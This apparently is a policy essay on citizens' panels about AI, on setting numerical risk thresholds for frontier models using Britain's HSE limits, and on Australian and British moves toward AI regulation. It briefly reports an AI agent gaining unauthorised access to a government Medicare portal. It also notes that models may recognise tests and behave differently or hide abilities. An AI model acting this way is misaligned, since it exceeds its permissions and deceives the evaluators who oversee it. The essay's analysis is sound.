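A citizens' panel gives people time and information before it asks for their opinion. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry held one on how large online platforms should use AI to deal with false information, including deepfakes. It worked with a Taiwanese university and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

The government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers and received 1,760 valid replies. Later, 447 people met online for an afternoon in 44 small groups. They had a briefing booklet with arguments for and against each proposal, questioned eight experts, and filled in a questionnaire before and after the meeting.

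The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens' Deliberative Assembly* reports that support for requiring platforms to detect AI-generated content rose by 2.6 percentage points to 89%. Support for suspending AI systems that break information standards fell by 6.9 points to 83.5%, and support for large fines fell by 4.4 points to 85.5%. Participants became slightly more cautious about punishment, but large majorities supported almost every measure both before and after the assembly.

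That makes the results hard to use. One of the assembly's four questions was whether to strengthen the platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. Afterwards, 85% agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility, and 86% agreed that the government should. A minister could cite the assembly in support of either option. The organisers would have learned more if they had made people choose between the two, as Lundgren and Tallberg did.

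The participants were also unusually well educated. The organisers matched them to the population by age, gender and region, but about 88% had a college or graduate degree, and 93% used a computer or the internet at work. The organisers had aimed for 54%.

Taiwan has the strongest claim that a public assembly on AI led to a law. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, has said that the assembly's ideas became law within months and that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94% in 2025, according to official sources. Tang says participants discussed digital signatures, platforms' liability for scams, and slowing connections to TikTok if it refused to accept liability.

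The ministry itself says only that the results "correspond to" a draft anti-fraud law that the cabinet had recently proposed. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the cabinet approved the anti-fraud bills on 9 May, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The bills included prison sentences for fraud, new police surveillance powers, and a requirement for foreign platforms to register in Taiwan and disclose their advertising clients. Officials had probably started writing such a large package before the assembly met.

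The law took effect on 31 July, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024). The assembly may well have helped it pass and strengthened the parts about platforms, which would be more influence than most panels have. But even if the 94% figure is right, it measures the effect of the law and its enforcement, so it doesn't show that the government would have passed a weaker law without the assembly.

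The assembly had one other traceable result. On 17 April the ministry discussed the public's concerns with large international AI companies, which responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models to Taiwan's AI evaluation centre. The arrangement was voluntary, like the testing agreements in Britain and the United States.

### Belgium's panel and its successors

Belgium held its panel during its six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. According to the presidency's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers invited 16,200 people and selected 60 of the 1,170 who volunteered. They sent half the invitations to people who were less well off, who are less likely to volunteer, and aimed for a third of the panel to be young. Members met for three weekends and received €320.

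The organisers asked the panel for a broad vision of how AI should develop in Europe, and the panel produced nine messages. It wanted AI to help workers without replacing them and people to stay involved in automated decisions. It also wanted action on deepfakes and AI's environmental impact. Its more specific ideas included a robot tax to pay for training and a minimum age for some AI applications.

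No law or budget can be traced to any of these messages. European negotiators had agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, two months before the panel first met. The Belgian foreign ministry said the panel's vision would inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government and inform their policies, which left both free to reject any particular idea. A notice from the Press Club in Brussels acknowledged that the Act did not fully match the panel's concerns, particularly on deepfakes and the environment. The EU has since banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes, but legislators had much more direct reasons to do so, including the harm to victims.

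More recent panels have also had little formal power. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) presents 20 proposals that 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up in November 2025, alongside a survey of 734 people. Two universities organised that assembly, so no minister had to respond to its proposals. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a permanent assembly, which could at least follow up on its own advice.

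Ireland might offer a stronger model. A parliamentary committee on AI included a citizens' assembly among the 85 recommendations in its first report (SCL, *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report*) and repeated the request in June 2026 (Fine Gael, *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ireland's earlier assembly on abortion led to a referendum, which gave its recommendations a way to become binding. Few AI questions require a change to the Irish constitution, so an assembly on AI would need another way to make its recommendations binding.

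### A vote on data centres

American voters had a more direct say on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that voters sided against the data centres in almost all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

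Voters in these places could refuse something AI companies wanted, which none of the panels could do. But the measures concerned local construction, and opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Nobody voted on whether a developer should release a model that can find software flaws, or on what tests the model should have to pass.

A ballot also mixes motives even more than a poll does. A resident who fears for the water supply and one who fears that AI will escape human control would cast the same vote. The results therefore don't show a mandate for frontier safety rules, though politicians may read them that way. The votes may not slow AI development much, because a company can often build in another county, and residents of the first town will still be able to use the model it trains there.

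Another weakness of local votes is that the voters bear most of a data centre's burdens, while its benefits are spread across the country. If every town refuses for this reason, a country could have fewer data centres than most of its citizens want. A national consultation can cover both the burdens and the benefits, but it can also omit the option of refusing.

Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet is inviting comments on proposed requirements for large data centres. Its consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), would require them to contribute to the energy transition, use less water, avoid raising costs for consumers, and consult local communities. It also proposes conditions for companies that train AI models in Australia, such as investing in local research. But the paper states that "we cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". Australians who oppose data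 centres, as voters in some American towns have, can still comment, but the government has already ruled out forgoing the investment.

### Is frontier AI too technical or too secret for the public?

The objection to asking the public about frontier models is that ordinary people can't judge whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and that governments can't show them the most important evidence. Some panels seem to support the first point. In 2023 the European Commission assembled 150 citizens to discuss virtual worlds, and one participant asked for a definition of the metaverse during the last of the three sessions.

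Petit and Oleart observed that panel and the Belgian one, and in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (2026) they largely blame the organisers. In the opening session on virtual worlds, experts answered participants' questions only on the last day, after the first deliberations, while an improvisational theatre troupe gave comic answers to the same questions. In Belgium the organisers provided no initial briefing papers and deliberately excluded how AI works from the discussions, because they considered the citizens' expertise "social and human, not technological". One member abstained from a vote because he felt he could contribute very little to the debate. These cases show that people struggle with a technical subject when nobody explains it properly, but they are weak evidence of what people could do with a good explanation.

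The results from Taiwan are more encouraging. Participants scored higher on a knowledge quiz after their afternoon of discussion, and they became more likely to see both good and bad effects of AI. The share who expected it to affect their personal lives positively rose by 14.6 percentage points, and the share who expected a negative effect rose by 11.9. One would hope for this from people who had learned about a complicated subject, although a quiz measures recall of facts, not the ability to weigh conflicting evidence.

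An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, comes closer to technical work. Aaronson recounts that they asked a representative group of Americans to write principles for Anthropic's language model, Claude, and compared a model trained on those principles with one trained on principles written by the company's researchers. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased and just as capable at core tasks. This is good evidence that members of the public can give engineers usable instructions, but not that they can judge how dangerous a model is.

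None of these panels had to decide how much evidence of danger should stop a release, so the public's ability to judge frontier risk remains mostly untested. A panel could leave the technical testing to scientists, who might report that a model's safeguards failed after six hours of attack and explain how much the model would help someone who broke them. The panel could then consider whether people should accept that risk in return for earlier access to the model's benefits. Under Renn's scheme, which matches participants to the type of risk, a disagreement over values like this is the strongest reason to involve the general public.

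Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. A panel would not need to see the anthrax recipe that the AI Security Institute's testers obtained, but its members would need to know roughly how much help it gave, and a government may want to keep even that secret. Juries sometimes hear evidence in closed court, and a small panel could do the same after security checks. Everyone else would then have to trust that officials had given the panel a fair account, which would weaken one of the main reasons for having a panel.

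Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, high levels of education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else. These respondents weren't AI experts, but most ministers, senior officials and executives come from the same part of society. If they alone decide how to balance safety and innovation, they will probably give safety less weight than the public would.

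### Consultation as delay or cover

Petit and Oleart attended every session of both European panels and took detailed notes. They accuse the panels of "citizenwashing", which means using citizens to make it look as if the public supports a policy that officials have already chosen.

Their evidence from Belgium mostly concerns how the organisers set up the discussion. The panel could discuss how AI should develop but had little room to question whether it should. More than 40 experts took part, largely from universities, consultancies and business, while trade unions and digital rights groups were absent. The suggested reading included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of its AI division. When a participant pointed out that a session on defence had discussed Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in war, a moderator interrupted and moved on to someone else.

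The panel's organisers thought participants were too critical of AI in the early sessions and changed the choice of speakers for the last one to "re-balance" their view. Over the course of the panel, members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The Belgian Presidency presents these changes as confirmation that panels transform their members. The members may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have responded to a friendlier set of speakers, and the figures don't show which.

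Governments could learn more from public discussions by also surveying a comparison group. When Meta and Stanford brought together nearly 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying and harassment in 2022, they gave the same questionnaires to a similar group that didn't take part. A comparison group can show whether the event changed people's minds, but not whether the speakers were balanced. To improve the balance, a government could let critics and supporters of its policy each choose some of the speakers.

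Petit and Oleart go too far when they argue that the panels' conclusions replicated the interests of large technology companies. The Belgian panel wrote that monopolies in AI give too much power to a few companies and are unsustainable in the long run. It also asked for a robot tax, which few technology companies would do. Petit and Oleart followed the plenary sessions, but they could observe only the French-speaking working groups. Still, a panel that disagrees with the companies can give a government political cover, because the government can praise the citizens for taking part and then ignore what they asked for.

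The organisers can have their own interests. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped run both panels, had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as the topic. A company that depends on governments for contracts also has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

There is less evidence that governments use consultation to delay. Colombia's ministry did the opposite, moving too fast for most people to notice. Deliberate delay is also hard to prove, because an honest consultation takes time and a minister who wants to stall can give the same reasons as one who wants to listen. Stalling would be easier to recognise if governments published a date for the decision before the consultation opened. Britain gave no such date when it promised in January 2025 to consult on a law for the most powerful models.

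Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which an average of only 32% of people across its member countries thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. The sixty Belgians were more hopeful, writing in the introduction to their report that they had done their part and expected decision makers to do the rest. Ten weeks after their last meeting, Belgium's presidency passed to Hungary, which had made them no promises about their report.

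## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a particular action becomes required. One example is how likely a disaster would have to be before a company must hold a model back. The organisers of Belgium's panel didn't ask its members that question. Researchers, companies and members of parliament all have some claim to set the threshold.

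### Researchers, companies or ministers

Casper and Mindermann treat risk thresholds partly as a research problem. They list "agreed risk thresholds" among the directions that matter in all seven of their policy areas, and they think rivals could cooperate on them. Better research can make a threshold easier to measure. In their example, an AI system that could substantially help with cyberattacks may count as an unacceptable risk, but they don't specify who would make that judgement. The Singapore agenda excludes policy research, so it doesn't cover the choice of threshold.

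In the European Union, the company decides how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code of Practice that deals with systemic risk, requires a company that signs it to describe and justify its own criteria for accepting each risk. The company normally uses risk tiers, which must be measurable and reflect what a model can do. It must also add a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves or users get round the safeguards. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold.

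CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in setting the criteria early, because a company then can't relax them when it is deciding whether to launch. This protection is limited because companies can still update their criteria if they record how and why, in some cases as late as two weeks before a model goes on sale. They must show the AI Office the new version within five business days, so the office would at least see a change made for the company's convenience.

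In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concludes that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Researchers would inform those decisions. The committee's list of ten gaps in Britain's arrangements begins with missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. That is a sensible place to start, because a regulator with the power to stop a release would need to know how much risk justifies stopping one.

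These positions conflict less than they seem to, because public officials can set the limit and experts can work out how to measure it, as with the American four-fifths rule on hiring. Companies are badly placed to set the limit, because it can determine whether they may sell a system that cost billions of dollars. Ministers have interests too, such as attracting investment, but voters can remove them from office.

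### From a test score to a decision

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model would help someone make a biological weapon. It gives novices harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, and lets half of the novices use the model. The table uses invented numbers to show the steps from the result to a decision.

| Step | Example | Fact or choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the capability | Novices complete 30% of the tasks with the model and 15% without it | Mostly fact, although testers choose the tasks |
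| Estimate the harm | The model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a successful attack each year | Fact, but with poor evidence |
| Set the threshold | The added chance must not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year | Choice |
| Act | Withhold the model, restrict it to approved scientists, or add safeguards and test again | Choice, with facts about what works |

Most of the uncertainty comes from converting the test score into an estimate of harm. The figure of 1 in 1,000 assumes that ten people a year try to make a weapon, that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and that the model doubles this chance, as it doubled the novices' scores. The model therefore adds 1 in 10,000 to each person's chance, or about 1 in 1,000 across all ten. If only one person a year tries, the added risk is 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold.

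The laboratory study does not measure how many people will try. An intelligence agency may know more about that than the company does, so there is a case for involving government in making the estimate as well as in choosing the threshold.

No study can establish that 1 in 5,000 is the right threshold. The final step also requires a choice, even when everyone knows how well each safeguard works. For example, restricting the model to approved scientists would keep most criminals from using it, but would also exclude students who have good ideas and no laboratory.

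The Code's tiers can make the choice of threshold hard to see. A company might define its highest acceptable tier as "cannot help a novice complete most of the steps in making a known weapon". To write this, the company must assume something about attackers and judge how much danger to accept, although the result looks like a technical description. The Code also requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. One company could use "moderate" for a 1 in 100 chance of disaster and another for 1 in 100,000.

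### The limits Britain uses for factories and power stations

Britain has used numerical limits for industrial hazards for decades. In *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. HSE rules out unacceptable risks whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. People live with tolerable risks in return for benefits such as jobs or electricity, and they regard broadly acceptable risks as trivial in their daily lives.

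Britain's Health and Safety Executive says that "tolerable" doesn't mean "acceptable". A family living beside a refinery may put up with it because it provides work and fuel, and still wish it were somewhere else. For the risk to be tolerable, they must also be confident that someone is controlling it properly, and that assurance is harder to give for an AI model that its own developer doesn't fully understand.

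| Risk | HSE's guideline |
|---|---|
| Death of an individual worker | Unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Death of any individual | Broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year |
| An accident at one major industrial site that kills 50 people or more | Intolerable above 1 in 5,000 a year |

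The limit of 1 in 10,000 makes some sense for the neighbours of a chemical plant. But if everyone in a country of 70 million bore a risk at that limit, the expected number of deaths would be:

70,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 7,000 a year

Gas fires, explosions and carbon monoxide killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain in the late 1990s. At that rate, a country of 70 million would have about 46 such deaths a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive recognises that a risk can be low for each person and still be unacceptable when added up across the population.

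A limit on each person's risk also doesn't distinguish between people dying separately and dying together. In a country of 70 million people, if 7,000 die in separate accidents every year, each person's annual risk is 1 in 10,000. The risk is the same if the only danger is an accident that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing the whole population. Most people would consider the second situation far worse, because nobody would be left to recover from it.

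This is why HSE needs a separate limit for large accidents. Suppose a chemical train accident on one long railway line killed 50 people every year, and everyone in the country was equally likely to be among them. Each person's risk would be about 1 in 1.4 million per year, which is low enough to be broadly acceptable. But HSE considers an accident of this size intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years, so the railway's accident rate would be 5,000 times the limit.

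HSE based its general limit of 1 in 5,000 on the level of risk that ministers had accepted for Canvey Island, on the Thames, where many people lived near industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. MPs now want a similar political process for AI.

Officials played a larger part in setting the individual limits. These go back to HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which a working group of HSE officials first produced in 1988, and they also reflect international agreements. In 1999, HSE consulted on using the same approach for other industries. It received more than 150 responses, and it reports that nobody identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. The public could comment on the limits but didn't choose them. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, applies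 the same framework, and HSE stated in June 2025 that it had no intention of changing the principles.

The numerical limits are seldom enough to decide a case. Most industries do much better than the limits require, and HSE calls the limits guidelines that people should interpret with common sense. Public concern can also lead to stricter rules than the numbers alone would. After four young people died in a canoeing accident at Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license companies that ran such activities. The risk of death had historically been low, but respondents to a public consultation supported licensing, and it became law.

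### One estimate, two decisions

Suppose an attack with the biological weapon in the earlier example would kill 500 people in a country of 70 million. Two analysts, Priya and Tom, agree on this death toll and on the added 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year.

Priya works out how much the model adds to each person's risk of death:

1/1,000 × 500/70,000,000 ≈ 1/140,000,000

This risk is about 140 times lower than the level HSE regards as broadly acceptable, so she would release the model. Tom uses the limit for accidents that kill 50 people or more, which is 1 in 5,000. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is five times higher, so he would hold the model back.

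Both use numbers published by HSE, and further tests of the model wouldn't settle their disagreement. Priya could point out that HSE designed Tom's limit for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a stadium crush, let alone a terrorist attack. Tom could reply that her limit allows almost any disaster if the country is large enough. Someone with authority would have to decide which limit applies to AI.

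The model's benefits make the choice harder. Suppose it would also help doctors save 20 lives a year. The expected loss from attacks is half a life a year (500 ÷ 1,000), so releasing the model would save far more people than it killed. HSE calls this kind of comparison a utility-based criterion. Under an equity-based criterion, everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever others would gain.

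HSE combines the two by applying an upper limit first and weighing costs against benefits only for risks below it. Tom would still refuse to release the model, unless he considered the 20 lives an exceptional reason. Refusing would be hard to defend to the patients' families, which is a good reason for ministers to make the decision in public.

Tom's limit also covers any disaster that kills 50 or more people, but a government would presumably want a stricter limit for 50,000 deaths. If the permitted chance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 50,000 is 1 in 5 million a year. If it falls with the square of the number, because people consider one huge disaster much worse than many small ones, the limit is 1 in 5 billion a year. Both calculations start from HSE's figure, and choosing between them is a value judgement that changes the limit by a factor of 1,000.

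### Do numerical limits make sense for AI?

There are no failure statistics for AI-enabled disasters like those for a refinery's valves and pumps, and data from one AI model may not apply to the next. A limit of 1 in 5,000 might seem useless if nobody can calculate the risk.

HSE had a similar problem with chemicals in 2001, when it often couldn't tell how likely a given exposure was to cause cancer or asthma. For some substances, it started with the highest exposure that had caused no observed harm and reduced it to allow for uncertainty. For others, where it couldn't identify a safe level, it set the limit at what employers could reasonably achieve in the jobs where exposure was hardest to control. A capability tier with a safety margin works in much the same way, since a regulator can enforce it without knowing the probability of death. Unlike chemicals, however, some AI models can recognise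 a test and may behave differently during it.

A government could instead require the company to prove that the risk is below the limit. This would give the company a strong reason to find better evidence. But even millions of successful test conversations can't show how many people will try to misuse a model, so a company might never be able to prove that its model meets the limit. The limit would then work as a ban. Some people would welcome that for the most capable models, but Parliament should debate it openly as a ban.

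Another objection is that people can't agree on the probabilities. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that people disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. In the biological weapon example, experts who expect one, ten or a hundred attempts a year would estimate the added risk at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100 respectively. The average is about 1 in 270, because the highest estimate is so much larger than the other two. A company would probably prefer the lowest estimate, the only one below Tom's limit.

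A limit makes this dispute easier to manage because the experts only have to agree on whether the probability is above 1 in 5,000, not on its exact value. An expert who estimates 1 in 1,000 and another who estimates 1 in 100 can agree that it is. The government can state in advance whether it will use the average, median or highest estimate when estimates fall on both sides of the limit.

Critics also worry about false precision. The Open University explains in its teaching material that a risk of "one in a million", which looks like a measurement, is an upper bound, and that the true risk is probably lower and may be zero. An AI risk estimate could easily be too low if testers fail to discover what a model can do. These are good reasons to publish estimates as ranges, but weaker reasons to avoid an exact limit. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is exact even though nobody knows precisely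 how many deaths it prevents. If an official calls the acceptable risk "moderate" instead of giving a number, the uncertainty is just as large and harder to see.

Companies may also treat a limit as permission to take any risk below it. HSE tries to prevent this by requiring them to keep reducing a tolerable risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where major accidents could happen, requires a company whose risk is in the tolerable region to make a specific case that it has done enough. An AI company under the same rule would have to explain why another month of work on its safeguards wasn't worthwhile.

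The way risks add up is harder to deal with. If companies release 20 models and each creates a separate 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster a year, the combined chance is about 1 in 250. HSE assesses everything one company controls on a site as a single activity, so an operator can't make a dangerous plant look safe by dividing it into parts. Under Europe's Code, each company judges the risks from its own models. A government that wanted to limit the total risk would have to divide the permitted risk among competing companies, and would have little control over models foreign companies had released for anyone to download.

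### Has any government set a number?

The European Union's AI rules include a numerical threshold for computing power, and China's include numerical criteria for checking training data. Neither government has used these numbers to set a maximum acceptable chance of a disaster.

The British government hasn't given MPs the definitions they asked for either. On 30 November 2026, twelve days after the MPs' report came out, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions from a parliamentary committee and offered four principles (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*): people should control AI at every level, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and everyone should try to get the most benefit from AI while closing down the risks.

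None of these principles defines or quantifies acceptable risk. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, told Burnham that they echoed many of its principles, and they do echo its calls for incident reporting and independent checks. But the experts are supposed to find out whether developers are managing risks "effectively", and they can't do that consistently until somebody decides how much risk may remain. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, so a definition could still follow.

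The organisers of the Taiwanese and Belgian panels didn't ask the public for a limit on risk. Asking people for a number would probably get poor answers, because few have a feel for the difference between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 50,000. A citizens' panel could more easily discuss what Priya and Tom disagree about: whether an attack that kills 500 people is worse than 500 separate deaths, and whether a company may expose everyone to a small risk to save some patients.

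The panel's members might not agree. HSE's *Taking account of societal concerns about risk* describes society as a collection of groups whose concerns often conflict. But the panel could show ministers where people disagree and why. Officials could then work out what limit each view implied, and ministers could choose one and defend it in Parliament, as they did with the risk at Canvey Island.

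## How Britain and Australia moved from testing towards regulation

In the second half of 2026, ministers in Britain and Australia began looking for firmer measures than voluntary testing, though neither country has set a limit on how much risk an AI model may pose. Australia announced a regulator and six legal duties for developers. Britain has far more testers than Australia, but by the end of November its government had not committed to a law on frontier models.

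### Australia consults, then drops its guardrails

Australia began consulting on AI rules in 2023, and by September 2024 it had a detailed proposal. AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024) describes a definition of high-risk AI, ten mandatory guardrails, and three ways to put them into law. Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, said people wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails". Two months later a Senate committee asked for a law covering the whole economy. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the senators wanted general-purpose models to count as high-risk.

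Tim Ayres replaced Husic in a reshuffle in May 2025. Henry Fraser, of the law school at Queensland University of Technology, writes that the proposal then "evaporated", after two and a half years of public consultation and expert advice. *Australian AI Update* (2026), a briefing by the law firm White & Case, notes that in August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against mandatory guardrails because it feared they would discourage innovation. Ayres may have dropped the proposal on his own initiative, or he may just have been more willing than Husic to follow the Commission's advice.

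The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 left out the guardrails. *Keep Australians safe*, its safety chapter, says that existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks and that each regulator is responsible for harms in its own field. The medicines regulator, for example, oversees AI in medical devices. The plan also created an AI Safety Institute to study "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developer built it. The Institute would advise the regulators who dealt with "downstream" harms, which people suffer when somebody uses a model.

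This division was simple, but it left a gap when the Institute found a dangerous ability in a new model before anyone had been harmed. The Institute could publish the finding or tell a minister, but no regulator was clearly responsible for making the developer act on it.

The National AI Plan only gave the Institute the job of supporting existing regulators, but some people expected more. iTnews' *Labor bets on agency to monitor AI companies* reported that the government meant it to be an industry watchdog as well as an authority on risk. In Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians*, a trade union leader looked forward to it holding technology companies accountable. The Institute received A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year. If a specialist costs A$250,000 a year to employ, that would pay for about 30 specialists, with nothing left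 for computers.

Fraser's most serious criticism is that the government's plan relied on existing laws that the consultation had found inadequate, and that the government didn't admit the contradiction. In February 2026 ministers also scrapped an expert advisory body that they had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up.

### A minister for each problem

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course on 15 July 2026. He promised mandatory national AI Standards and created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate them. The specific commitments mostly concerned data centres and copyright, and dangerous models got much less attention. Data centre operators, for instance, would have to generate more energy than they used.

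Five days later, six ministers published the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*, a list that named the minister in charge of each item. Most of the items predated the list, and Fraser traces their history.

| Priority | Minister in charge | Earlier history |
|---|---|---|
| A digital duty of care, so that companies build in safety and act early against harm | Communications | Promised in late 2024 |
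| A second round of privacy reform | Attorney-General | Consultation promised in 2024 |
| AI safety at work | Employment and Workplace Relations | Already a priority of a forum that includes employers and unions |
| Consumer protection, including prices based on surveillance and purchases by AI agents | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury | Treasury found in October 2025 that consumer law was broadly adequate |
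| A framework for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | A royal commission recommended it in July 2023 |

Naming ministers is useful even when the policies are old, because an MP then knows whom to ask if the duty of care is late again. But naming them doesn't make the policies fit together, and Fraser couldn't tell whether the Office of AI would have any part in them.

None of the five priorities covered the dangers of frontier models, which remained the Institute's responsibility. The Institute had begun testing frontier systems, was working with CSIRO, the national science agency, on research that included alignment, and had finished a project on the risks of many AI agents interacting. In July 2026, a minister was therefore responsible for consumer harms such as overcharging by AI agents, while loss of control was left to a small research programme.

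### The Medicare portal and the six duties

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) reports that the government didn't find out until September, when OpenAI emailed a generic public inbox. The damage was slight, because the agent obtained no personal details and the government has since made the data public, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Ministers were at least as alarmed by OpenAI's three-month delay in telling them as by the breach itself.

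A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, wrote to Albanese in October with its early advice. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee wanted independent experts stationed inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee the company would support mandatory incident reporting.

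The government had meanwhile ordered its own rapid review, and on 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Some of them only ask the government to consider a change, so accepting them doesn't commit him to making it. One such change is a "failure to prevent" offence, which Business Standard's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) describes as covering a company that creates a model and doesn't take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.

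On the same day Albanese announced a new regulator, with power to impose "significant penalties", and six duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. They would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and reduce major risks from their models;
- report incidents to the government quickly;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
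- publish safety and security frameworks and keep them up to date;
- follow the standards as these change with the technology.

None of this is law yet. EconoTimes reports that the government has not set the size of the penalties or a date for the bill, and plans to consult further first.

It's also uncertain how much power an Australian regulator would have over companies in California. Anna-Maria Arabia, who heads the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks a regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain, which means attracting companies to train models there. A company with an expensive data centre in New South Wales would find it harder to ignore the regulator. But a government competing to attract data centres may be reluctant to fine their owners.

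### What came back and what didn't

Set beside the ten guardrails of 2024, the six duties restore perhaps half of the earlier plan.

| Guardrail proposed in 2024 | Counterpart in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a process for accountability | Yes, as a safety and security framework |
| Manage risks | Yes, for major risks from models |
| Protect systems and govern data quality | Security only |
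| Test models and monitor them in use | Partly, through independent evaluation |
| Keep meaningful human oversight | None announced |
| Tell people when AI is involved | None announced |
| Let affected people challenge the outcome | None announced |
| Share information with other companies in the supply chain | Partly, through published frameworks |
| Keep records that outsiders can check | None announced |
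| Assess and certify compliance | Partly, through independent evaluation |

The six duties also cover fewer companies, because they apply only to frontier developers. The guardrails would have applied both to developers and to organisations that used AI in high-risk settings, so a bank or an employer could have been responsible. Under the 2024 plan, a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool would have learned that software was involved and been able to contest the result. The six duties give applicants neither protection, though the privacy and workplace reforms might eventually help them.

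However, the guardrails had no heading for reporting incidents to the government, the duty whose absence was most obvious in June. The government has brought back most of the duties developers would owe the state, but very few of those companies would owe the people affected by their systems.

### The British law that never arrived

Britain has relied on voluntary testing since 2023. In January 2025 ministers promised a law on the most powerful models, but it has not appeared. Kanishka Narayan (2026), then a junior minister in the science department, set out the government's position at the time in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April. He said the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, while the Institute built up evidence to inform government decisions.

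Regulating at the point of use works well for a tool that reads X-rays, because a health regulator can judge it in a hospital. But it leaves nobody in charge of a model that hasn't yet reached users, and Australia's plan has the same gap. In a Lords debate in June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer pointed out that ministers were legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated" over AI safety, and attributed this to fear of impeding growth.

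When ministers abolished the science department in July, Narayan moved to the Cabinet Office with the Institute and gained a seat at the cabinet table. This made him a more senior spokesman for AI safety, but he didn't yet want a law. On 23 September Narayan (2026) assured Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At the Labour Party conference around that time, he said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

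Narayan argued that Britain had already, in effect, banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, who thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Britain did ban building such a system, that would not stop someone from building one in Texas.

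### Factory inspectors without a Factory Act

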